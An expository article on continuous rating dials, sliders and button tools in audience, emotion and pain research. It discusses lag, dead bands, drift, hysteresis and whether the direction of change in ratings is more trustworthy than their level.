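# Continuous rating dials and sliders: what moment-by-moment ratings measure and whether they can train agents

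## How ratings are collected in audience research, emotion research and pain research

A continuous rating is a judgement that a person keeps updating during an event, such as a radio programme, an argument with a spouse or a medical procedure. The person turns a knob, moves a slider, scrolls a wheel or gives a number when asked, and the values in time order form a trace. Broadcasters, psychologists and doctors adopted the method for different purposes, and their designs differ considerably. The question the rater answers and how often values are recorded both matter a great deal. A rater's inactivity is hard to interpret because they may have nothing new to report or may have stopped paying attention.

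### Audience research

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and Frank Stanton, a psychologist at the American radio network CBS, developed the best-known early device, the Program Analyzer, in the late 1930s. About ten listeners at a time sat in a room and heard a programme. Each listener had a green button to press during passages they liked and a red one for passages they disliked, and pressed neither when indifferent. The presses moved pens on a roll of paper that ran at a steady speed, so the researchers could match every press to a moment in the programme. Afterwards an interviewer went back over the programme with the group and asked people why they had pressed where they did.

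Buttons of this kind record when a listener liked something but not how much, so mild amusement and helpless laughter leave the same mark on the paper. A listener who holds the button down gives a crude continuous rating with three levels, while one who taps it records only a time. Pressing nothing officially means indifference, but an inattentive listener leaves the same record. The interview could partly distinguish indifference from inattention.

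Later audience researchers moved to dials, which record a level. A dial always has a position, so the equipment can read a value every second even when nobody moves it. This gives researchers the strength of a reaction as well as its direction, but the dial keeps recording the last rating when a viewer stops paying attention. If she turns it to 80 at a good joke and then drifts off, the record stays at 80 until she comes back. Buttons record an inattentive listener as neutral, which pulls the group average towards the middle, whereas inattentive dial users hold the average near its old value, which looks just like a slow response.

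Rating dials are most familiar from televised election debates. A broadcaster or campaign gives a few dozen voters handheld dials, which usually run from 0 to 100 and start at a neutral 50, and asks them to show how favourably they feel about what they are hearing. A computer reads the dials about once a second and plots the group's average as a moving line. A flat stretch at 50 is the hardest part of the line to interpret, because voters may find the answer middling or may not have touched their dials yet.

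Moment-by-moment ratings can also be collected with paper and pencil. In *Warmth in Advertising*, Aaker, Stayman and Hagerty (1986) used a "warmth monitor", in which viewers drew a line down a sheet of paper while a television commercial ran, moving the pencil right as they felt more warmth and left as they felt less. The scale ran from no warmth at all to being emotionally moved. They found that warmth could rise and fall substantially within a commercial of less than a minute, and that bodily arousal changed along with it. The method's advantage over almost all electronic dials is that it distinguishes a viewer whose feeling is steady, who draws a straight vertical line, from one who has forgotten the task and stops drawing. Its weakness is that the viewer's hand sets the time axis. If a viewer speeds up halfway through, the second half of the commercial takes up too much paper, and the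 researcher has to guess which part of the line belongs to which shot.

*PAGAN* (Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2019) presents a web platform with three rating tools, all operated with the up and down arrow keys. In GTrace, the rater moves a cursor along a bounded scale with guide marks for seven steps, and the cursor leaves a trail that soon fades. RankTrace draws a line with no upper or lower limit and keeps its whole history in view. BTrace returns to buttons but has raters report change, pressing one key for "more than before" and the other for "less than before", which the software logs as +1 and −1.

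On the Program Analyzer, pressing nothing meant "I neither like nor dislike this". With BTrace it means "no change", whether the rater's current level is high or low. To get the level, a researcher has to add up the presses, so after *p* presses of "more" and *m* of "less", the trace is *p* − *m* above its starting point. The sum gives the direction of change but little information about its size, and one forgotten press leaves every later value off by one.

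Thirty-six people tried the tools on three clips of about two minutes each: footage of a shooter game, a trailer for the series *Game of Thrones*, and a conversation between a person and an angry virtual character. They rated arousal, meaning how stirring they found the clip, using a randomly assigned tool for each clip. Seventeen people named BTrace, which uses buttons, the least intuitive tool, and five named it the most intuitive. Four named RankTrace the least intuitive, and sixteen named it the most intuitive.

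The logs from this study also illustrate how hard it is to interpret a rater's inactivity. Most raters found the conversation the dullest of the clips. BTrace traces of it averaged 85 samples, against 302 for the game, and GTrace traces averaged 133, against 429. Raters may have been bored, or they may have been correctly reporting that little was going on. RankTrace showed the opposite pattern, with 229 samples for the game and 425 for the conversation, and each average comes from only 8 to 14 traces, so these differences are weak evidence. Melhart and colleagues dealt with the clearest cases by discarding any trace with fewer than three samples or less than a minute of viewing, which together with the rest of the clean-up removed 15 per cent of the data. Their platform also pauses the video when a rater switches to another browser tab, but it can't detect a rater who leaves the tab open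 and looks away.

### Emotion research

People can easily turn a dial while watching a commercial, but not while arguing with a spouse, so Robert Levenson and John Gottman collected ratings afterwards in their research on marriage. In their laboratory, a couple talked for fifteen minutes about the events of the day and then for fifteen minutes about a problem in the marriage, while cameras and physiological sensors recorded them. On a later day, each spouse returned alone, watched the recording and turned a dial to show how he or she had felt at each point. The dial ran from extremely negative through neutral to extremely positive, and a computer averaged its position over ten-second periods. This kind of rating is called a cued-recall rating. It is continuous, like a concurrent rating, but people give it afterwards with a recording as the prompt, whereas they give a concurrent rating during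 the experience.

In *A Valid Procedure for Obtaining Self-Report of Affect in Marital Interaction*, Gottman and Levenson (1985) tested whether spouses who rate a video of their own conversation report what they felt at the time or how they react to the video. The 30 couples gave more negative ratings to their talk about a marital problem than to their talk about the day. Husbands' and wives' ratings, made separately, were significantly correlated over time, and they agreed with trained observers' coding of the tapes. The spouses wore sensors again while watching, and their physiological responses tended to repeat the pattern from the original conversation, as if they were reliving it.

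That is good evidence that the dial tracks something real about the conversation. It is weaker evidence that the spouses' ratings match those they would have given during the conversation, because no ratings were collected then. A wife who winces at her own remark on the tape might have felt justified when she made it. A still dial could mean either that a spouse's feelings haven't changed or that the spouse has stopped paying attention, though people probably pay closer attention to a recording of their own argument than to most television.

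Park, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *K-EmoCon, a Multimodal Sensor Dataset for Continuous Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conversations*, used a later version of this method, without a dial. They paired 32 students for debates of about ten minutes on whether South Korea's Jeju Island should accept refugees from Yemen. The researchers wanted a natural conversation, and asking for ratings during the debate would have interrupted it. Instead, the students took a fifteen-minute break and then watched two recordings, one of themselves and one of their opponent. For every five seconds of footage, they rated how aroused and how positive the person had felt on scales from 1 to 5, rated five emotions such as anger and cheerfulness on scales from 1 to 4, and made two choices from lists of further states. The researchers chose five-second intervals because studies of conversation had found that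 a speaker's turn lasts about that long on average.

The form requires an entry in every five-second row, so students had to type the number for neutral even when nothing changed. An average debate comes to about 130 rows of nine entries, and each student rated two recordings, so each had to make about 2,300 entries in the hour allowed. Most of the entries were neutral. Park and colleagues attribute this to ordinary life, in which people are more often neutral than angry or sad, and they also suspect that a formal debate led the students to hold their feelings in. Both explanations are plausible, but so is fatigue, because neutral is the easiest value to repeat when filling in 2,300 boxes. The data can't show whether students who entered neutral felt that way or were just repeating the easiest value.

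The camera angle is another difficulty, because the students saw themselves from outside, and someone watching their own face may start to judge it as an observer would. Park and colleagues also had footage from head-mounted cameras, which came closer to the wearer's own view, but it left out too much detail, such as where the wearer had been looking. They therefore used the outside view and told the students to report what they had felt and to disregard what their faces seemed to show. It is unclear how well people can follow that instruction.

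Much emotion research also uses observers as raters, because a recording can be shown to as many of them as the budget allows. The standard early tool was FEELTRACE, which Roddy Cowie and colleagues introduced in 2000. The rater watches a recording of a person and moves a pointer inside a circle on the screen, and the computer logs the pointer's position throughout. The horizontal axis runs from negative to positive feeling and the vertical axis from passive to active, so each position gives two values. Anger is at the upper left and contentment towards the lower right. A still pointer means that the person on the screen has not changed on either dimension, or that the rater is busy with one dimension and has stopped tracking the other.

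The second possibility is part of why later tools collect ratings on one dimension at a time. Melhart and colleagues attribute this change to the mental load of judging two dimensions together, which can lead raters to prioritize one over the other. A researcher who still wants both now has to show the recording twice, which doubles the work in an already laborious method. Perhaps this is why many collections of emotion data have no moment-by-moment ratings. Park and colleagues compare their dataset with twelve earlier ones, of which two contain continuous traces and seven have a single label for each film clip or task.

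Researchers often use the new tools to study video games, which are eventful and easy to record. *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* (Melhart, Barthet and Yannakakis, 2025) uses the GameVibe collection, which has 120 one-minute clips from 30 first-person shooter games. Five of the twenty raters watched each clip, scrolling a mouse wheel up when engagement rose and down when it fell. The instructions associated high engagement with "a feeling of tension, excitement, and readiness" and low engagement with boredom and a loss of interest in the game.

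The definition leaves unclear whose tension raters should report. Melhart and colleagues treat the traces as the viewer's engagement. Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing Your Annotator*, had given raters the same definition for clips from a similar set of games, but they describe the target as the player's engagement, as seen by a third person. A rater who finds a frantic firefight tedious to watch would scroll in opposite directions under these two readings.

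The wheel produces a nearly continuous signal, but Melhart and colleagues averaged each trace over three-second windows, which left 19 values for a one-minute clip. They then used only whether each value was higher or lower than the one before, according to the majority of the five raters. They dropped windows without a change, because earlier work had found such points too noisy to predict, and in some analyses they also dropped changes below a small threshold, such as 5 per cent. This is a drastic way to handle raters who stop moving the wheel, because it treats stillness as missing data. It removes lapses of attention, but also any record of steady absorption or of a long, dull walk down a corridor.

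Barthet and colleagues tried to detect the lapses directly by giving raters two one-minute tasks with known right answers before the games. The raters scrolled a wheel to follow the brightness of a green screen in one task and the pitch of a tone in the other, so a wheel that stayed still while the signal changed had to be an error. Ten of the raters were researchers and students from the University of Malta, who worked in a laboratory. The other ten worked at home and were the best of 25 people hired through an online marketplace for small jobs. The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how often the rater's trace moves in the same direction as the true signal, where 0 means half the time.

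| Task | Laboratory raters | Online raters |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| Pitch | 0.20 | −0.34 |

Even the laboratory group scored poorly, given how simple the tasks are. Lag may be part of the reason, because a rater who follows the brightness a second late moves the wrong way just after each turning point. The online raters did much worse. Some of them may have been careless and also lacked the right equipment, since the pitch task needs sound and the brightness task needs a decent screen.

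Barthet and colleagues then asked whether the two minutes of testing could predict who would rate the games reliably, meaning in line with the rest of the rater's own group. The test predicted this correctly for 16 of the 20 people. That figure makes the test look better than it is, because ten of the 16 were online raters, who all scored below zero on both the tasks and the games. Among the ten laboratory raters, the test was right about six, and three of its four mistakes were people it would have excluded who went on to rate the games well. The test can therefore screen out raters who cannot or will not do the job at all, but it is much less useful for deciding between competent ones. Because it covers only the first two minutes, it also cannot detect raters whose attention drifts later in the session.

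All these screen tools rely on the rater being able to glance at the scale, but a virtual reality headset hides the keyboard and leaves no margin under the video for a rating line. In *RCEA-360VR*, Xue and colleagues (2021) had 32 people rate 360-degree videos with a handheld joystick while a coloured sign at the edge of their view showed the current rating, so they could check it without looking away from the scene. Unlike a dial, which stays where it is when released, a sprung joystick returns to the centre. A rater who stops paying attention and lets go is therefore recorded as neutral, much as with Lazarsfeld and Stanton's buttons.

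### Pain research

Doctors usually ask about pain after a procedure, and the patient gives a retrospective rating, a single judgement of the whole experience. *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (Redelmeier and Kahneman, 1996) examined how this rating relates to the pain patients report during the procedure. The study followed 154 patients through a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 through lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Every 60 seconds, patients rated their pain at that moment from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst). Afterwards, they judged the total pain of the procedure.

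The judgements of the total followed two features of the trace closely: its highest value, and its level over the last three minutes. Length hardly mattered, although the colonoscopies ran from about four minutes to more than an hour. This is the peak-end rule. In its simplest form, for momentary ratings *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, it predicts a retrospective rating close to

(max *r* + *r*ₙ) / 2

with no term for duration. A sum of the ratings would behave quite differently, since each further minute of pain would add to it.

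Prompting patients for a rating every minute makes lapses in attention visible, because a patient who has stopped attending gives no answer, although one who answers "four" eleven times in a row could still be doing so from habit. The method misses whatever happens between prompts. If the prompts fall at random with respect to the pain, a ten-second spasm has a one in six chance of coinciding with one. Over many patients this evens out in the average, because a spasm that coincides with a prompt counts as if it had lasted the full minute. The peak, however, is understated on average, because the highest sampled rating can equal the true maximum or fall short of it but never exceed it. The error is largest for pain that comes in short bursts. Patients may correct for this without being asked, by reporting a spasm that ended five seconds before the prompt, but the record would then show the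 peak at the wrong time.

The peak-end rule depends on the peak, which minute-by-minute sampling measures worst. This probably does not undermine the finding, because errors in the measured peak would normally weaken its correlation with the later judgement, and the correlation was still strong. But a minute-by-minute record cannot reliably show the size of the true maximum or when it occurred.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice while using the other hand to rate their discomfort continuously. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way, then continued for another 30 seconds as the water warmed by 1 °C. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, though less so for most students, so the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more.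 When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 students chose the long one.

The continuous record was useful here because the students did not all experience the extra half-minute in the same way. As the water warmed, discomfort dropped clearly for some and barely changed for others. About four in five of those whose discomfort fell chose the long trial, while the other students were split roughly evenly between the two trials. The hospital's rating schedule would have missed this difference. Its prompt at 60 seconds would have found each student in water at 14 °C on both trials, with the same answer to give each time. The milder ending, whose effect the experiment was testing, would have been over before the next prompt.

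Most pain laboratories now use some form of computerised visual analogue scale. The person moves a slider along a line between "no pain" and "the worst pain imaginable", and a computer reads its position several times a second, usually as a number from 0 to 100. A motionless slider is ambiguous in the same way as a motionless dial, but the experimenter controls the stimulus and knows when it changed. If the slider stays still while a hot plate heats up, the experimenter can tell that the person has stopped updating the rating, as with the green screen.

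Pain ratings can change greatly within seconds. In *Transient Analgesia Evoked by Noxious Stimulus Offset*, Grill and Coghill (2002) heated a patch of skin to 49 °C for five seconds, then 50 °C for five, then 49 °C for twenty. After the return to 49 °C, pain ratings fell far below those for a constant 49 °C. The sequence takes half a minute, so ratings collected once a minute could miss it entirely.

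## How earlier dial positions shape later ratings

Two viewers who feel the same about a film can have their dials in different places because one has just come down from a high rating and the other has just come up from a low one. This effect is called hysteresis, which means that the rating of a stimulus level depends on whether the stimulus rose or fell to reach it.

The usual way to look for an effect of earlier dial positions on later ratings is to raise a stimulus steadily, such as the temperature of a hot plate, then lower it at the same speed and plot the rating against the stimulus instead of against time. If ratings depended only on the present temperature, the plot would follow the same line up and down. If it forms a loop, the rater has given two different ratings at the same temperature, for which there are several possible reasons.

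### The loop that lag produces

Response lag, the time between a change in the stimulus and the matching change in the rating, is enough to make a loop. Suppose a rater reports perfectly but *L* seconds late, and the stimulus changes by *s* units a second. As the stimulus passes level *x* on the way up, the dial shows where the stimulus was *L* seconds ago, which is *x* − *sL*. On the way down it shows *x* + *sL*. The gap between the two legs is therefore

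(*x* + *sL*) − (*x* − *sL*) = 2*sL*

At a rate of 0.5 units a second and a lag *L* of 2 seconds, the rising and falling legs are 2 units apart. They come together near the peak because the dial keeps rising for the first *L* seconds of the fall.

Raters may also be slower in one direction than the other. When a laser heated the back of people's hands, their pain ratings followed a 1 °C rise after about half a second but took longer to follow an equal fall. If rises and falls have different lags, the gap is *s* times the sum of the two lags, so it still grows in proportion to speed.

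A researcher can therefore check for lag by slowing the change. If lag causes the 2-unit gap, the gap shrinks to 1 unit at half the speed and almost disappears at a tenth of the speed. A researcher who has estimated the lag can also shift the trace back by that amount, which closes the loop. If a gap remains when the change is slow, it has another cause. Either the experience is different on the way down, or the feeling is the same and the dial has stuck. Researchers need to know which, because they will want to keep a real difference in experience but remove a dial error.

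### When the experience depends on its own history

Painful heat is the clearest case of an experience that depends on what came before it. The steep drop in pain when heat returns from 50 to 49 °C, described earlier, is called offset analgesia. Grill and Coghill also compared small steps in both directions between 47 and 50 °C. Drops of 1 to 3 °C changed the ratings by as much as 271 per cent more than rises of the same size, or nearly four times as much. They could not distinguish the relief after these small drops from the relief after a 15 °C drop to a harmless warm temperature.

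Slow or reluctant slider movement can't explain offset analgesia, because it would make raters report too little relief after a small drop in the stimulus. That would put the falling leg of the loop above the rising leg, but offset analgesia puts it below. Brain scans also show altered activity during offset analgesia in parts of the midbrain and brainstem that help reduce pain. It seems that the nervous system exaggerates the drop and the rating accurately reflects the pain felt.

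The effect appears to depend on more than the last temperature. Most experiments on offset analgesia raise the heat before lowering it, and *No temporal contrast enhancement of simple decreases in noxious heat* reports no such enhancement when the heat drops without that earlier rise. *Onset hyperalgesia and offset analgesia* reports that a brief dip in painful heat changes the pain people report afterwards at the original temperature, just as a brief rise does. A correction based only on the previous dial position would miss both effects, since different heat histories can end on the same temperature.

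Heat also hurts more when it comes on quickly than when it comes on slowly, according to evidence cited in *Offset analgesia and onset hyperalgesia with different stimulus ranges* (Fust, Lalouni and colleagues, 2021). But continuous ratings barely reflect the rate of cooling between 0.1 and 0.5 °C a second, an observation that *Predictive Dynamics of Human Pain Perception* sets out to reproduce with a mathematical model. A fixed lag alone would produce a gap five times as wide at 0.5 °C a second as at 0.1.

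Very slow sweeps bring a different problem, because pain changes over time even at a constant temperature. In one set of trials with constant heat of 43 to 49 °C for up to half a minute, real-time ratings fell over time at low and moderate temperatures and rose at the highest. A hot plate that takes a minute to warm and cool leaves plenty of time for such changes, so ratings at the same temperature can differ between warming and cooling even if the rater reports pain perfectly. If this loop persists when the temperature changes slowly, lag can't be the whole explanation, but in pain research that isn't evidence that the dial causes it.

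Some researchers avoid the lag by excluding the periods when it matters. *A Computational Framework for Understanding the Impact of Prior Experiences on Pain* omits the period just after each temperature change from its simulations of offset analgesia and takes the median pain over the rest of each step. These medians are much less sensitive to lag, but they don't capture what happened in the excluded seconds.

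Ratings of video quality are harder to interpret. In *Temporal Hysteresis Model of Time Varying Subjective Video Quality* (2011), Seshadrinathan and Bovik had 38 people watch 150 versions of ten short clips, each with faults such as those from heavy compression or a poor wireless connection. Viewers moved a slider between "Bad" and "Excellent" as each clip played. Their ratings fell sharply when the picture deteriorated and rose only slowly once it recovered, so a good picture got a poor rating if it came just after a bad one. Seshadrinathan and Bovik think this happens because viewers remember the fault and keep marking the picture down for it.

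They may well be right, since an equal lag in both directions wouldn't produce such an uneven response. But a viewer who lowers the rating as soon as a fault appears, then doesn't bother to raise it when the fault is repaired, would produce the same trace without any lingering displeasure. The experiment had no condition that could distinguish the two explanations.

Seshadrinathan and Bovik did build the idea into a formula for predicting quality scores:

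predicted quality = 0.8 × current quality + 0.2 × remembered quality

Remembered quality is the worst quality in the previous two seconds. Current quality is an average over the next two seconds that gives the worst moments the most weight. Combining the two raised the rank correlation between an automatic quality measure called MOVIE and the viewers' overall scores from 0.79 to 0.84. The gain is useful, but it is weak evidence for memory because the results were similar for any weight above 0.5 on current quality. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra weight on bad moments rather than from including remembered quality.

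Hysteresis is also one reason Chen, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling the Time-Varying Subjective Quality of HTTP Video Streams With Rate Adaptations*, find moment-by-moment ratings of streamed video hard to predict. They use a Hammerstein–Wiener model, which passes the input through a curve, then a filter that carries some of the past forward, then another curve. A streaming company can use such a model to predict where the slider will be without knowing why it lingers there, but someone who wants to know what the viewer felt still has to find out why.

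### When the dial sticks

The simplest model of a sticky dial has a dead band, a range of error that the rater tolerates. Call the feeling *f*, the dial position *d* and the threshold θ. The rater compares the two and follows one rule:

if |*f* − *d*| > θ, turn the dial to *f*; otherwise leave it alone

This behavior is reasonable because small differences in feeling are hard to notice and turning the dial takes attention away from the film.

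With a threshold of 5, a viewer whose dial is at 50 turns it to 56 when her feeling rises to 56, because the difference is 6. If the dial is at 60 and her feeling falls to 56, the difference is only 4 and she leaves it at 60. The same feeling has produced ratings of 56 and 60, and the 4-unit difference lasts until her feeling moves far enough from the dial. Shifting the trace in time can't correct this. Averaging over raters may not help much either, because everyone watches the film in the same order and many will reach the scene with their dials on the same side of what they now feel.

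When the feeling changes gradually, the dial follows in steps. It is between 0 and 5 units too low as the feeling rises and between 0 and 5 units too high as it falls, so ratings of the same feeling on the way up and on the way down differ by about 5 units on average, at any speed. If a rater turns the dial only until it is no longer clearly wrong, instead of all the way to the feeling, the dial trails by the full 5 units in each direction and the gap is 10.

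Raters might also move too little each time without having a threshold. In a partial-adjustment model, the rater closes a fraction *k* of the remaining distance at every step:

*d*ₜ = *d*ₜ₋₁ + *k*(*f*ₜ − *d*ₜ₋₁)

With *k* = 0.5 and one step a second, a feeling that jumps from 50 to 70 produces ratings of 60, 65, 67.5 and so on. During a steady sweep, the dial eventually trails the feeling by *s*(1 − *k*)/*k*, so the loop shrinks at slower speeds, as it does with lag. A sudden change distinguishes the two, because a delayed rater's trace stays flat and then jumps all the way to the new level, while partial adjustment moves it there gradually.

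Drift is a separate effect, in which a rater's use of the scale changes over time. A rater may use 60 for mild amusement at the start of a comedy and for hearty amusement an hour later. Because one leg of a sweep always comes after the other, drift can look like hysteresis. A slower sweep makes the problem worse by leaving more time between the two legs.

| Cause | Average gap between the legs | At half the speed |
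|---|---|---|
| Lag of *L* seconds | 2*sL* | Halves |
| Partial adjustment, one step a second | 2*s*(1 − *k*)/*k* | Halves |
| Dead band with threshold θ | θ | Stays the same |
| Steady drift | Drift per second × seconds between passes | Doubles |

Real raters probably combine several of these, and a combination could by chance produce a similar gap at two speeds. It helps to run half the sessions with the fall before the rise. Drift then raises ratings on whichever leg came later, while a dead band still leaves them higher on the falling leg.

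A feeling that goes past the end of the scale distorts later ratings as well as the current one. Suppose a horror film raises a viewer's tension to 100, the top of the dial, and then to what would be 115. The dial stays at 100. When her tension falls back to 100, she notices a drop of 15 and turns the dial down to 85. She has reported every change she could, but she now gives 85 to the same tension she first rated 100. A cautious viewer might avoid this by keeping the top of the scale in reserve, but then she has to guess how frightening the rest of the film will be.

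### What survey sliders show about starting positions

Survey researchers have studied more directly how a slider's starting position affects answers, because they can randomize it in online questionnaires. *Where Should I Start?* reports four such experiments, the largest with 3,744 respondents. On 101-point scales, significantly more people answered exactly 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the slider started at that number. On 7- and 21-point scales, the starting position had no consistent effect.

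A dead band would produce the cluster of answers at the exact starting point. Someone who would answer 53 finds the slider at 50 and leaves it there. Neighbouring answers on a 7-point scale are about 17 of these units apart, so leaving the slider alone is more often clearly wrong. People who skip questions by ignoring the slider would also produce a cluster, but it would probably appear on the coarse scales too.

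Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021), in *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, also found that the handle's initial position affected answers in two surveys of students at the University of Trento, with 6,343 and 4,124 respondents. Showing numbers beside the slider led respondents to round their answers more often. Rounding creates a kind of dead band, since a rater who prefers multiples of ten will not distinguish 56 from 60.

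The physical movement also seems to matter. In six studies, *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments* (Brucks and Levav, 2025) compared dragging a slider with clicking a button on the same scale. According to an account from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, everyone in the first study had to deselect a "start" button, so both groups began at the same point. People who dragged gave answers closer to that point than people who clicked. Brucks and Levav attribute this to attention, because people dragging a slider consider each option on the way, beginning with those near the start. This looks more like partial adjustment than a dead band, since people do move but stop short.

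It is uncertain how far this effect applies to rating dials. It may be weaker there, because someone rating a film has many chances to correct a poor setting, while a survey respondent answers only once. A dial's current position is also the rater's own last answer, which is usually a better guess at the next one than the arbitrary starting position of a survey slider. But every movement of a dial starts from some position, so even a slight pull toward that position could recur hundreds of times in a session.

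The survey results apply most directly to the opening seconds, when the dial is still where the experimenter put it. Seshadrinathan and Bovik set their slider to the centre before every clip and found that viewers took about a second to respond, so they discarded the first second of ratings. A clip of eight to ten seconds still leaves enough ratings after that cut, but no similar cut can remove the influence of positions that raters choose later.

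### Ratings of a known signal

Nobody knows exactly how amused a viewer is from moment to moment, so it is hard to say when a rating is wrong. Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan (2018), in *A Novel Method for Human Bias Correction of Continuous-Time Annotations*, avoided this problem by using a video that showed only green. Ten raters (nine according to a later paper by the same group) moved a slider between 0 and 1 to match the colour's changing intensity. One version, task A, lasted 267 seconds and included stretches of constant colour, while the other, task B, lasted 178 seconds and had none.

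The researchers aligned the traces in time and averaged them. The average correlated with the true intensity at 0.906 in task A and 0.969 in task B. The individual traces were less accurate. Raters overshot when the colour changed quickly, and they moved the slider when the colour was not changing, perhaps to correct an earlier setting. They also gave the same shade different values at different times. Booth and colleagues describe this as a conflict between following the trends and staying consistent over the whole task.

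Overshoot doesn't fit the sticky-dial models, because both a dead band and partial adjustment predict that raters stop at the right value or short of it. Perhaps raters are reluctant to move the dial and then control it poorly once they do. Overshoot could also look like offset analgesia, because a rater who moves the slider down too far reports too much relief. But to produce the asymmetry in the pain ratings, overshoot would have to be much stronger when ratings fall than when they rise.

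Booth and Narayanan (2024) point out in *People make mistakes* that averaging doesn't remove errors that many raters make in the same way. To correct such errors, the team picked out nearly constant stretches of the average trace, asked people which stretches had more similar shades, and moved each stretch up or down to fit the answers. The correlation rose to 0.967 in task A and 0.988 in task B. In task A, a correlation based only on rank order had started higher, at 0.946, and fell slightly to 0.939. So the averaged trace had put the shades in roughly the right order, and its main error was in the spacing between them.

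*Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (Mundnich, Booth and colleagues, 2019) then replaced the slider with comparisons between shades, using one frame from each second of the videos. Online workers saw a reference shade and two others, and chose which of the two was closer to the reference. For task A, a reconstruction from about 47,000 answers, at two cents each, had a correlation of 0.975 with the actual rise and fall of the colour. The better of two methods for combining slider traces reached 0.906. For task B, about 14,000 answers gave 0.971, no better than the 0.975 from slider traces.

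The slider may not explain the whole difference in task A, because the workers making comparisons saw isolated frames in random order, so their eyes had no chance to get used to a slowly brightening screen. The result shows that raters lose accuracy when they follow the signal in real time, but not how much of the loss comes from perception and how much from moving the slider. Comparing isolated frames is also less useful for a film or a conversation, where a single frame out of context may mean very little.

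### Experiments that separate the causes

The most direct test is to move the dial without changing the experience. For example, software can shift an on-screen slider by a random amount halfway through a film. Raters who have seen the same scenes then differ only in where the slider is, so any lasting difference in their ratings comes from the shift.

Small shifts are the most useful for studying a dead band. If the feeling is 56 and the threshold is 5, a rater will leave a slider that software has moved to 52 or 60, but will return it to 56 from 30. Researchers could therefore estimate the threshold by plotting how often raters correct shifts of different sizes. Large shifts are better for detecting partial adjustment, because raters should move the slider most of the way back but stop short, on the side it was shifted to. The Harris Poll's *Slider Scale Initiation Point* (2024) describes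 a survey version of this idea, in which a follow-up slider started at 0 for 5,719 American adults and at their own earlier answer for another 5,750. In a continuous task, raters might notice the slider jump and take it as a hint, or become more careful for a while.

To test whether earlier material changes the experience itself, an experimenter can show the same passage after two different lead-ins, with the slider reset to the same position before it starts. For example, some viewers might see twenty seconds of mild comedy after a funeral scene, and others might see it after a farce. If their ratings still differ well after the reset, the lead-ins have probably changed the viewers' feelings or standards. Each viewer should see the passage only once, because a joke is less funny the second time.

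Experimenters can also check the slider against an answer given without it. They pause the film, hide the slider, and ask the viewer for a number. A viewer who feels 56 but whose slider is stuck at 60 might then type 55. She may also remember the slider's last position and repeat it, so a comparison works better. The experimenter replays two earlier passages that got the same rating and asks which was funnier. If most viewers choose the passage where their rating had risen to that value over the one where it had fallen to it, the slider was misleading. A dead band predicts this pattern, because viewers who rate a passage 60 tend to feel more than 60 when their rating has been rising and less than 60 when it has been falling.

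Seshadrinathan and Bovik could have used any of these tests on the slow recoveries they observed. If viewers asked to type a score two seconds after the fault still rated the repaired picture as poor, memory would be the better explanation.

### The case for trusting only the direction of change

Some researchers would avoid most of these problems by ignoring where the dial is and recording only whether it goes up or down. Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso (2017) argue that emotions are relative by nature. In their view, people judge a moment against what they have recently felt and have no fixed internal scale for it. They recommend preference learning, in which a model learns which of two moments ranks higher instead of predicting a score. *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (2025) similarly argues that people struggle to put feelings on a fixed scale and that anchoring and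 recent experience distort their absolute ratings.

Booth and Narayanan assume that a rater's dial shows *P*(*x*), where *x* is the true value and *P* is some function that rises whenever *x* rises. The function may stretch one part of the scale and compress another, and it may differ between raters. Under this assumption, the direction in which the dial moves reliably shows whether *x* rose or fell, even though the dial's position is not a reliable measure of *x*.

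This assumption leaves out hysteresis, because a function of the present value alone can't give 56 on one occasion and 60 on another for the same value. Some kinds of path dependence distort the direction of ratings more than others. A rater with a dead band misses small changes but never turns the dial the wrong way. Lag is worse, because if the quantity being rated reverses direction every five seconds and the rater lags by two seconds, the direction is wrong 40 per cent of the time until someone corrects for the delay. The movements that Booth and colleagues saw while the green stayed constant are false changes of direction, and so is the return from an overshoot.

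Any claim that raters capture trends reliably should therefore state a time scale. In the green-screen test by Barthet and colleagues, described earlier, the laboratory raters scored 0.09, which means that their traces moved in the right direction only about 55 per cent of the time. That result is hard to reconcile with the view that direction is the trustworthy part of a trace. Lag and small corrections probably make moment-to-moment comparisons unreliable, while the direction over ten or twenty seconds may be quite accurate.

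RankTrace, the tool without upper or lower limits that Melhart and colleagues tested, shows raters their earlier ratings so they can judge each new moment against previous ones. Lopes, Yannakakis and Liapis (2017) first built it with a wheel instead of arrow keys. Several people who tried an early version with limits had wanted to go beyond them.

Lopes and colleagues had 14 people play a horror game set in a haunted manor and then rate their own tension while watching recordings. A bracelet measured skin conductance during play, since sweating increases with stress. The researchers divided each tension trace into windows based on when the player entered a room, then tested which feature of the trace best predicted short bursts of skin conductance. The average slope did best, with rank correlations of up to 0.19, while correlations for the average level were close to zero.

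This favours direction over level, but not by much. Even the best correlation accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in ranks. The researchers had also removed the slowly changing part of skin conductance and kept only the bursts, and a measure of change will naturally do better at predicting another measure of change. The average level might have done better against the slow part. They also did not compare the wheel with a version that had limits, so the benefit of removing the limits remains untested.

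A later experiment suggests that the direction of rating changes works better for some questions than others. In *The Ordinal Annotation Game*, Pinitas (2026) reduced traces to up, down or no change. He scaled each trace to run from 0 to 1 and counted any movement smaller than 0.05 as no change, a dead band applied by the analyst. One unusually large turn of the wheel widens a trace's range, so scaling can shrink later movements below the threshold, and they are then counted as no change.

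Among 20 people rating colour or pitch, those who changed their labels more often also agreed more with the majority. Among five people rating how engaging video games looked, the more active raters agreed less with the majority. Pinitas concludes that people share a standard for colour but each use their own for engagement. This is plausible, but if the majority label for the games was usually "no change", anyone who moved the wheel would have automatically disagreed with it. There were also only five game raters, and the games differed from the colours and pitches in other ways.

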